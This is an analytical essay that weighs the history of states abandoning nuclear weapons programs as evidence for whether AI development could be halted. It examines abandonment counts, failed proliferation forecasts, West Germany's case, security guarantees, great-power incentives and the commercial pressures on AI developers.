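# Limits of the Analogy Between Nuclear Abandonment and Halting AI Development

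## The record of abandoned nuclear programs and the argument drawn from it

Nuclear abandonment, which scholars also call nuclear reversal, is a state's decision to end a nuclear weapons effort or give up weapons it already has. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a larger number once studied or worked on them and went no further. This history interests some writers on artificial intelligence because it is evidence against a common view in their field, that nobody can stop a powerful technology once it becomes feasible. If that were a general law, most of the states that looked into nuclear weapons would now have them. A halt to AI, meaning a deliberate stop to the development of more capable systems by one developer or by all of them, may therefore be less far-fetched than it sounds.

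### How many states stopped

Philipp Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, sorted the states that took an interest in the bomb by how far they got. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which draws on Bleek's work, defines each stage. A state explores the bomb when its leaders look into whether a weapon is possible and desirable, or when they build up relevant capabilities without a dedicated program. It pursues the bomb when it runs an active program to get a weapon or the ability to make one at short notice. It acquires the bomb when it has a nuclear device it can deliver, for which a test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient.

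Bleek counted 31 states that at least explored nuclear weapons and 10 that acquired them. Sources differ by one on how many launched programs. Harvard's Belfer Center, one of the paper's two publishers, gives 17. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the other publisher, gives 16 in its notice of the paper. Gudbergsdottir's announcement for Bleek's own institute also gives 16 and credits the count to the paper's introduction. This difference matters little, but it matters a great deal whether one starts from the states that explored nuclear weapons or only from those that launched programs.

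| Starting group | States in the group | Went no further, or gave up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the bomb | 31 | 21 never acquired it | 68% |
| Launched a program | 16 or 17 | 6 or 7 never acquired it | 38% or 41% |
| Acquired the bomb | 10 | 1 dismantled its arsenal | 10% |

South Africa is the only case in the last row. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, it is the only country that had nuclear weapons and dismantled all of them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up warheads, but these were Soviet weapons left on their territory, and the three states never had operational control of them.

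Most states that considered the bomb never built it, but fewer than half of those that tried to build it gave up. Of the 21 states in the first row, 14 or 15 never launched a program. The share that stopped falls as commitment rises, which matters for the comparison with AI because the companies now training frontier AI, the most capable current general models, are well past wondering whether it is possible and desirable. They look more like states with a running program than states commissioning a feasibility study. About 40% of states with a running program stopped, though the sample is very small.

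Another count also happens to total 31, but it is based on states' ability to build a bomb rather than their interest in one. It covers states that had the technical capacity at some time between 1939 and 2012, 10 of which went on to acquire arsenals.

Some states lack nuclear weapons because someone destroyed their facilities, which is not evidence that they chose to stop. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at Longview Philanthropy, reviews the history in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iraq still pursued nuclear weapons after the 1981 raid, and special United Nations inspection teams found and destroyed a covert weapons program there after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, which Our World in Data lists as the only recent pursuer, is another such case. The timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations'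 *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* runs up to the recent American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

Other states stopped only partway and turned to nuclear hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without building one. According to Robichaud, two dozen countries retain some such ability. Bleek's categories cannot separate hedging cleanly from pursuit, because a program aimed only at having the option to build a bomb at short notice counts as pursuit. A government that secured that option and went no further would appear among the states that never acquired a weapon, even though it may have achieved its goal.

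Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) that intelligence services and scholars often ascribed an intent to build weapons to states that had little or no such intent. If so, some of the 21 had nothing to abandon. If, for illustration, seven of them never had a genuine interest in weapons, the abandonment rate among explorers would drop from 21 of 31 to 14 of 24, or 58%.

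Even after all these deductions, some countries clearly chose to give up their programs. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* recounts that Sweden worked for more than 20 years on a program capable of producing its own arsenal. Although nobody had bombed its reactors, Sweden then signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons.

A state that freely gives up nuclear weapons development can later reverse that choice. Levite warned in an earlier article, *Never Say Never Again*, that some states might drop their restraint and resume weapons development. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) expected growing pressure on states to seek weapons or to hedge. Public opinion is not a firm barrier. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* (2026) found that in 27 countries without nuclear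 weapons, 36% of respondents favored their own country developing them and 37% opposed it.

### The forecasts that failed

Even so, almost everyone who tried to predict the spread of the bomb expected much more of it than occurred. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted doing so. He was generalizing from a handful of cases, but his view was common. Robichaud cites the scholar Moeed Yusuf's survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, in which an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies treated the spread of weapons to new states as inevitable.

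In the best-remembered warning about nuclear proliferation, President Kennedy told a news conference on 21 March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer, he raised the possible total for the 1970s to 25. Gard (2012) quotes both passages in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. There were fewer than ten nuclear powers at the end of the 1970s.

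Kennedy was relying in part on a secret study that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month before. Robichaud takes its contents from Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), a review of declassified documents. McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The list was more accurate than its reputation suggests. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never acquired nuclear weapons. McNamara's larger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow as the cost of a weapon fell, perhaps to a half or a fifth of what it had been. After 1974, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did.

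Robichaud attributes the error to an assumption that the obstacles were technical, so weapons would spread wherever the technology did. In 1949, American analysts had made the opposite error and underestimated what a determined government could do. An intelligence report put the first Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Later forecasters overestimated how many governments would be that determined.

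The forecasts may also have failed partly because they prompted efforts to prevent what they predicted. The United States and the Soviet Union expected many new nuclear states, started negotiations in 1965 and had a treaty by 1968. If their efforts prevented that spread, Kennedy's numbers may have been a fair estimate of what would have happened without them. This reading is compatible with the view that a halt to AI is possible, since supporters of a halt also propose a deliberate effort. But it weakens the case for expecting dangerous technologies to be abandoned without one.

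### The case against inevitability

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the opposing view in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb. According to the Obsolete newsletter's writer, who attacked the line in an essay for the *Guardian*, people usually defend it by arguing that artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, is too useful to leave unbuilt, and that if one laboratory holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead.

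Robichaud answers that "the possible is not inevitable", and the nuclear case fits this answer because so many countries could have built a bomb. The knowledge of how to build one did not stay secret for long. Many countries obtained nuclear facilities through civilian trade, including the American Atoms for Peace program. North Korea and Pakistan later proved that a country of modest means could succeed if it accepted the sacrifices. Nearly every other major invention of the 1940s, from the jet engine to the electronic computer, spread around the world. But most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them, and almost all kept to that decision. Outside pressure and promises of protection changed the balance for many governments, but on Robichaud's account the choice was still theirs.

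Robichaud also argues that people who want rules for AI should not despair if the first ones look weak, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first too. It had no effective verification, and France, China and several states with active weapons programs had not joined. Building a stronger system took about three decades and a series of shocks, including India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret program.

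Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, makes a broader case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas defines restraint as indefinitely holding off on developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and gives examples that extend well beyond nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, was never built. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early internet-like project. In AI, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas also cites the nuclear record, in which a majority of some 31 to 38 programs "undertaken or considered" were abandoned.

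Maas's essay also explains why such cases seem rare. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while weapons that nobody built leave little or no record. When a record does survive, observers tend to assume in hindsight that the technology was never workable and that its developers would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. People therefore undercount restraint, and the list of known cases is probably too short.

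The argument that abandoned projects are undercounted because they are forgotten is a good one for technologies in general, but weaker for nuclear weapons. Governments, spies and scholars have watched nuclear programs more closely than almost any other kind of weapons work, so few can have been forgotten. If Levite is right, these observers made the opposite mistake and recorded ambitions that did not exist. It is also uncertain how many forgotten projects would count as restraint, since many must have ended because they would not have worked. Maas concedes that this was the apparent reason in some of the known cases, and that others ended because of cost, redundancy or political infighting. Concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure appears to have been decisive in only "a few cases".

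Neither author claims that a halt to AI would be easy. Maas writes that the history offers no blueprint, that restraint may turn out to be undesirable, and that earlier restraint was easier for several reasons that don't apply to AI, such as the absence of profitable uses along the way. Maas treats restraint as a backup strategy that deserves study. Robichaud thinks blocking all further AI development would be undesirable even if it were possible, and warns that comparisons between nuclear technology and AI can break down quickly. Robichaud also grants that the effort to contain nuclear weapons was much better at limiting the number of countries with a bomb than at limiting the size of their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cold War with 57,000 weapons between them.

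### Three claims inside the argument

The argument from nuclear abandonment is persuasive partly because it treats three claims of very different strength as one. The existence claim is that actors able to build a powerful technology sometimes decline to. The frequency claim is that they often decline. The transfer claim is that whatever made them decline is also present for AI, or that people could create it.

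Sweden alone is nearly enough to establish the existence claim, and so to refute Altman's line taken literally. But a more careful believer in inevitability can reply that somebody will build the technology even if most decline, and that ten states did build the bomb.

The frequency claim is harder to settle. Maas's essay opens with "dozens of voluntarily cancelled state nuclear weapons programs", but Bleek's figures do not support "dozens". Six or seven launched programs ended without a weapon, South Africa's ended after it had built several, and not all of these endings were voluntary. Even counting states that only explored the option, the total is 22. The wider list of unbuilt technologies does not give a rate either, because there is no matching list of technologies that were considered and then built. The evidence supports saying that abandonment happens more often than most people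 suppose, but little more.

The transfer claim depends on why nuclear programs were abandoned, not on how many were. Even a thousand cases would be irrelevant to AI if they all depended on a condition that AI developers do not face, while a single case might be instructive if governments could reproduce its cause. The disclaimers in Maas's and Robichaud's essays are mostly admissions that these causes may not carry over to AI.

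Some scholars reply that an analogy can be useful without carrying over in this way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of such work point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy, that private firms lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that writers use the analogy in ways that do not require close similarity. They draw concepts from it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They also draw warnings from it, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic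 energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Finally, the analogy widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

Hatz's review excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which biases it against papers that concluded only that the comparison is useless. It covers the early governance of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but not states' decisions to give up the bomb. Hatz's defense nonetheless fits the existence claim well, because showing that governments have declined a weapon within their reach can widen what people will consider, however different uranium and software may be. The defense does not support the frequency claim, which depends on the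 counts. Nor does it support the transfer claim, because Hatz expressly distinguishes these looser uses from the direct transfer of policy, which does require close similarity. Anyone who cites the nuclear record to show that a halt to AI is achievable, and not merely conceivable, still has to explain why the states that stopped did so.

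## Who gave up the bomb, and how much outside pressure mattered

One explanation of why states gave up the bomb is that most of them were middle powers, which have industrial and diplomatic weight but are not among the leading military powers of their time. A superpower could promise to defend them if they did without the bomb and punish them if they did not. Nobody could do the same to the superpowers, which built tens of thousands of warheads. If this explanation is right, these cases are of very little use to supporters of an AI halt, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country has a protector whose support it could lose.

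A well-known theory of proliferation fits this objection. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only two kinds of state decide that the bomb is essential to their security: very powerful states, and weak states without ironclad security guarantees. A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, sometimes with its own nuclear weapons. If the theory is right, the two countries that matter most for AI are in the first group, which tends to build the bomb.

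West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally. That is hard to reconcile with any theory that protection alone keeps states from wanting the bomb.

### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a patron may have to threaten an ally with abandonment as well as promise to protect it. As Miller (2016) explains the argument in *Article Review 50*, a state in danger can never be sure that its patron will keep its word in future, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and its own bomb. To stop the ally from building one, the patron must threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally goes ahead, and promise to maintain or increase it if the ally stops. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the patron's military help. By Gerzhoy's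 count, 12 of 27 American clients, or 44%, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

In 1954, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. In return, the Western allies ended their occupation and brought the country into NATO. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons that West German soldiers could physically access.

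In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) uses archival records to show how fragile this arrangement looked from Bonn, the West German capital. President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive ground forces. In July 1956, the *New York Times* carried an unsubstantiated report of a plan to cut the US Army by a third. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, warned Washington that Europe was losing confidence in it, and predicted in a letter that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within four years. West German leaders also did not want a permanently inferior status in the alliance when Britain already had the bomb and France was working on one.

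That October, Adenauer made his minister of atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, minister of defense. By the end of 1957, West Germany had quietly begun a joint project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. The project did not break the letter of West Germany's promise, which covered only production on German soil. Charles de Gaulle, not Washington, cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

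West Germany never started another weapons project, but it kept the option open. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the 1954 promise held only while circumstances remained unchanged. Bonn resisted early drafts of a nonproliferation treaty and built up a large civilian nuclear industry. An American intelligence estimate of June 1963, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, found no sign of plans for an independent weapon. Three years later, according to the National Security Archive, another estimate concluded that West Germany could produce enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb within two years.

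Washington used both threats and offers, though the threats are harder to establish. In September 1962, Kennedy said that if the Germans began a weapons program, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might have to "haul out". But he said this to the British defense minister, not to the Germans. Gerzhoy's argument relies heavily on a later warning, from February 1968, when President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, that a West German bomb would tear the alliance apart and that West Germany might well be destroyed in the period that followed.

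The main offer at first was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force with multinational crews. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of its own. Britain and France disliked it, the Soviet Union campaigned against it, and the Johnson administration eventually dropped it. Washington then offered a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO committee. AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020) credits the group with giving West Germany a greater voice in NATO's nuclear planning while closing off an independent deterrent. Lanoszka is less impressed, because the group could only consult. The superpowers also softened the Non-Proliferation Treaty by letting European inspectors enforce its controls in West Germany, which feared Soviet industrial espionage, and by limiting the treaty's term to 25 years.

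Even so, Kurt Kiesinger, who became chancellor in 1966, never approved the treaty. His coalition was divided over it, and Strauss threatened to resign and bring the government down. Willy Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election and signed the treaty on 28 November. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc was unlikely to trust that policy until West Germany accepted the treaty. According to *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026), Bonn attached conditions to its signature, including the continuation of NATO's collective security and the American nuclear guarantee.

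Lanoszka therefore doubts that American threats decided the matter. West German leaders had already ruled out their own bomb by the time Rostow issued his warning, and Barzel apparently left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger. Economic pressure did not work well either. Washington wanted Bonn to offset the cost of American troops by buying American weapons, but in the first year of one agreement West Germany paid only $267 million of $1.14 billion. When Brandt signed, the Nixon administration was staying out of the decision.

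Some of Lanoszka's evidence supports Gerzhoy, however. Kiesinger admitted in 1969 that West Germany could do nothing against a superpower and would have to sign in the end. Brandt's main adviser wrote that the country could not risk acting alone against its allies. West German leaders knew how much they depended on the United States even without an explicit threat. Domestic politics decided when the country signed, but fear of isolation made it very hard to refuse forever. The United States and China have much less to fear from isolation, so the case supports the objection on either scholar's account.

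Miller admires Gerzhoy's article but finds two gaps in it. First, Gerzhoy never makes clear what is enough to reassure an ally. Troops and consultation may not be, since West Germany showed interest in nuclear weapons again after the United States dropped the Multilateral Force. Second, Gerzhoy doesn't explain why allies start programs at all if they can expect their patron to punish them. Miller suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s. The first international rules against building more capable AI would also lack a credible reputation for enforcement.

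### The other states that stopped

Scholars disagree about how much American influence explains the wider record. Levite gives the United States the main credit for creating a political climate that encouraged other states to hold back. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many states with a case study of South Korea, and concludes that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

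Other statistical work is less clear. Lanoszka cites one study that found protected states were about as likely as unprotected ones to have a weapons program, and another that found only a weak correlation between alliances and proliferation. This is probably partly because Washington gave its guarantees to states in danger, which also had the most reason to want a bomb. A simple comparison would then understate the guarantees' effect.

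Lanoszka concludes that alliances are better at preventing a nuclear weapons program from starting than at stopping one that exists. South Korea began its program in reaction to President Nixon's withdrawal of American troops. Between 1974 and 1976, Washington pressed it to cancel the program and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but South Korea kept violating nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s. Threatening to abandon an ally feeds the fear that made it want a bomb. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure works better, provided that the ally depends on its patron in those areas. The conclusion about alliances is discouraging for an AI halt, which would have to stop programs that are already running.

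The political scientist Etel Solingen explains these decisions by domestic politics instead. She argues that governments open to the outside world tend to accept nonproliferation, while inward-looking ones are more likely to seek the bomb. Lanoszka finds that domestic politics explains the timing of West Germany's signature better than American pressure does, and reports that Australia dropped its nuclear effort when the Labor Party came to power. Solingen's theory is the best reply that supporters of an AI halt have to the objection, because a country without a patron can still have domestic reasons to stop.

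Lanoszka's list of nuclear efforts through 2012 can be used to count how many of the states that stopped had a patron. Fourteen countries on the list ended their weapons activity before 2012 and have no bomb today. West Germany is not one of them because the list does not show it as having its own weapons program.

| Tie to a superpower | States that stopped | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal alliance | Argentina, Australia, Romania, South Korea, Taiwan | 5 |
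| Informal alignment | Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, South Africa | 6 |
| None | Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia | 3 |

Eleven of the fourteen had some tie to a superpower, so the objection is right about most cases. But only five had a formal alliance, and Taiwan lost its treaty with the United States before its program ended. A tie is also not the same as protection. Iraq, for example, leaned toward the Soviet Union but lost its program to war and United Nations inspectors.

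South Africa dismantled its whole arsenal even though it had no alliance treaty that Washington could threaten to cancel. This is strong evidence that a state can give up the bomb without a formal security guarantee. It is weaker evidence about great powers, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival in its region and gave up its weapons as the Cold War was ending.

Sweden is a better counterexample because it was close to the Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance. But it may have had some informal protection. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, counts it among the "US allies and partners" that shelved their nuclear ambitions.

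Ukraine fits the objection well. In 1994 it agreed to give up its Soviet warheads in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia later invaded it. The invasion may make other countries less willing to give up a strategic advantage in exchange for promises.

Several of these states, then, stopped without a formal protector. None of them was a leading military power.

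### What happens when protection weakens

If guarantees help to restrain allies, doubts about those guarantees should revive interest in the bomb. This is happening now. Dalton, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in March 2026 that nuclear weapons were under at least some public debate in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. For decades, concern about proliferation centered on hostile states such as North Korea and Iran, but many of the most likely candidates now are countries under American protection.

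Germany has gone furthest in reopening the question of whether to have its own nuclear weapons, which seemed closed in 1969. In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced talks with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, on a European nuclear deterrent. A German brigadier general has said publicly that the country needs its own tactical nuclear weapons. One survey found Germans evenly split on whether they need a bomb, though others found a majority against. Payne notes that the debate is almost entirely about whether the United States still wants to defend Europe, rather than whether it has the weapons to do so. Adenauer had much the same worry about the American commitment in 1956.

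So far this is mostly talk, and Payne doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under present conditions. Sweden also complicates the story, because it gave up its program when it had no alliance and is debating the bomb again now that it belongs to NATO. Fear of Russia must explain part of the new interest.

A state that decided to build a bomb would also face harsher pressure. Dalton points out that a weapon takes years to develop, and opponents can use that time to try to stop it with air strikes, assassinations, sabotage or sanctions. This danger might not fade until the state had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive an attack. American allies would be more likely to face sabotage or sanctions than air strikes. China has already frozen tourism to South Korea and cut off critical minerals to Japan, over disputes that probably mattered less to it than a South Korean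 or Japanese bomb would. Force and economic punishment can therefore restrain a state that no longer trusts its protector, but they work best against weak states.

### What could replace a patron for AI

Governments can stop the companies that build frontier AI. In May 2025, the researcher Carl Shulman commented on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay that calls for holding off on human-level AI until people are confident that it is safe. He wrote that the American and Chinese governments could forbid their own companies to race toward AI that might overthrow the government, if they took that danger seriously enough. No higher authority can stop the two governments in the same way.

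Countries racing to build AI might not need outside pressure to stop, according to a 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it could be closer to a stag hunt, because very advanced AI may endanger the country that builds it. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race.

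Carlsmith illustrates the argument with invented figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it and the rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and eventually 10% if neither rushes to build it. In that last case, the resulting world falls somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival. If you expect the rival to rush, rushing lowers the risk and gives your country a better result if humanity survives. But if you expect the rival to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and your country gains only more influence over the world if humanity survives.

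To apply these figures, suppose that extinction is worth nothing to you, a world led by your country is worth *L*, and a shared one is worth *S*. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.9*S* and rushing is worth 0.5*L*, so waiting is better whenever *S* is more than about 56% of *L*. Most governments could probably accept that. But if going slowly cut the risk only to 40%, *S* would have to be more than 83% of *L*, and a government that cared a great deal about leading might rush. The argument therefore depends on whether extra time makes AI much safer.

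Carlsmith's argument is the best answer to the objection that great powers never stop, because it rests on a reason for restraint that the nuclear superpowers mostly lacked. A new warhead threatened the enemy far more directly than it threatened its owner. The closest nuclear parallel may be Argentina and Brazil, regional rivals whose nuclear efforts both ended in 1990, according to Lanoszka's list. However, neither was competing for world leadership.

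The argument also depends on both governments believing in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in it will race regardless, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Carlsmith claims that assuming the other side will cheat can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but does not claim that the incentives favor restraint without any enforcement.

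Shulman's main point in the 2025 discussion was that an American slowdown without an agreement that holds would shrink the country's lead over China. The United States would then have less time for safety work and less room to pause later, when a pause would matter most. Shulman compares this to nuclear disarmament, favoring agreements to cut arsenals but opposing NATO destroying all its weapons at once, which would leave it open to extortion by Russia and China. Similarly, in Carlsmith's figures, a country that stops while its rival carries on faces a 60% risk instead of 50%.

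Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways stopping alone might still help. The rival might gain a large enough lead to be more careful. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He thought the third was partly true, but that the gap would still close and most of the slowing would come early, when it mattered less. Nobody can settle this from nuclear history, because no superpower has ever disarmed alone. On balance, Shulman's view seems safer to plan around, and it supports an agreement between the two governments, which Shulman also says advocates should demand.

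An agreement need not be entirely voluntary. Carlsmith describes possibilities ranging from a treaty that both countries join freely to restraint that one imposes on the other. Deterrence by sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, falls in between. Carlsmith finds such deterrence dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail if either side learned to defend itself. More direct attacks would risk a war between great powers.

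American and Chinese pressure on other countries is more promising. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, which West Germany wanted, and Moscow softened its stance on NATO's nuclear arrangements. The United States and China could strike a similar bargain over AI. They would have the kind of economic and technological leverage that Lanoszka considers most effective, because frontier AI depends on chips from a narrow supply chain.

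Such pressure would have limits. German conservatives denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower diktat, and other countries could say the same of an AI agreement made without them. West Germany also kept much of its nuclear capability after it signed. By 1976, it had seven power reactors running and could enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel. A country under pressure over AI might likewise agree not to train frontier models while keeping the engineers and computers that would let it start quickly. Even if Washington and Beijing restrained other countries, the most dangerous development would continue unless they also limited their own AI work.

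## Commercial development and the economic value of AI

To limit AI work at home, the US and Chinese governments would have to stop companies from improving a product that sells. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons did not have this problem, because they owned their weapons programs, which made no money. Critics of the nuclear comparison therefore argue that nobody can cancel AI as a government cancels its own project, because many firms build it. They also argue that AI brings in revenue at every stage, so its developers always have a new reason to continue.

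Maas, who uses the nuclear record to argue that restraint is possible, grants much of this. On Maas's account, projects were easier to abandon when development was long and uncertain with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution firmly controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas wrote in 2022 that these features seemed absent or weaker for AI. Public aversion has probably grown since then. ABC News noted growing unease about the technology's risks in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but investors still put in a record sum when the AI developer first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

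### Many firms, two governments

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. They infer that even harsh restrictions would be hard to enforce, because governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge that advanced AI requires. Industry still dominated in 2025, when firms built 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) on their own and five with universities. Universities built one alone, and the other two are classed as "other", but the report has no separate category for government.

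These counts make the frontier look more dispersed than it is. The Stanford list is hand-picked and includes some models for their citations or historical importance. Even so, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models, or 44%. American organizations contributed 50 and Chinese ones 30, together about five in six, allowing for some double counting of joint work. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. They say this lets the two governments decide what controls to place on advanced systems. On this view, a halt requires action by two governments rather than agreement among dozens of firms.

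American officials have already stopped a private company's models within hours, without owning the company or explaining their security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control order on the afternoon of 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The models had launched three days earlier, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

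The order covered access to two finished models but did not stop development. According to the dates in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Anthropic had a stronger successor on the market by early September. Officials can easily see whether a company has switched off a public model, but it would be much harder for them to see whether it had stopped training the next one.

A developer might also stop voluntarily. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stockholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects most of the directors and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. A separate company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on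 matters that go to stockholders generally. A small group could therefore choose caution over profit and cancel Anthropic's program, but it could not cancel other developers' programs.

In China, the state is also an investor. Quartz reports an estimate that government guidance funds have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. This investment probably gives Beijing more influence over its developers than regulation alone would, but also a stake in their success.

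A halt by a few leading firms would be fragile because other developers follow them closely. Some of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. Raschka calculated from a benchmark index that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score a closed commercial model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

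Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private data. Laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be even wider.

If only the leading firms stopped, others could reach the same level within months, though they might slow down without leaders to imitate. A lasting halt would have to cover many more companies, but most of the important ones are still under the authority of the US or Chinese government. The risk that other firms catch up is therefore a strong objection to a voluntary pact among three or four laboratories, but a much weaker one to a halt that both governments enforce.

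### Income along the way

A bomb program has no customers, whereas AI developers sell each model while they work on the next. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. It reached $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by the end of July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at $81 billion three months later. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 businesses each bring in more than $100,000 a year for the company, up from 950 in September 2025.

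Sales do not always cover costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic did better, taking in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in computing costs. But the objection requires only that AI earn money while it is being developed, and it does. Even a company losing money can use its sales to persuade investors to finance the next model.

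In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn give AI's generality as one reason it differs commercially from the bomb. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most geopolitically important use of fission is still the bomb.

Their other reason is that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one crude weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. A government that stopped before building its first bomb gave up a single large gain that it did not yet have. An AI developer would give up the next improvement whenever it stopped, and no stage is an obvious stopping point.

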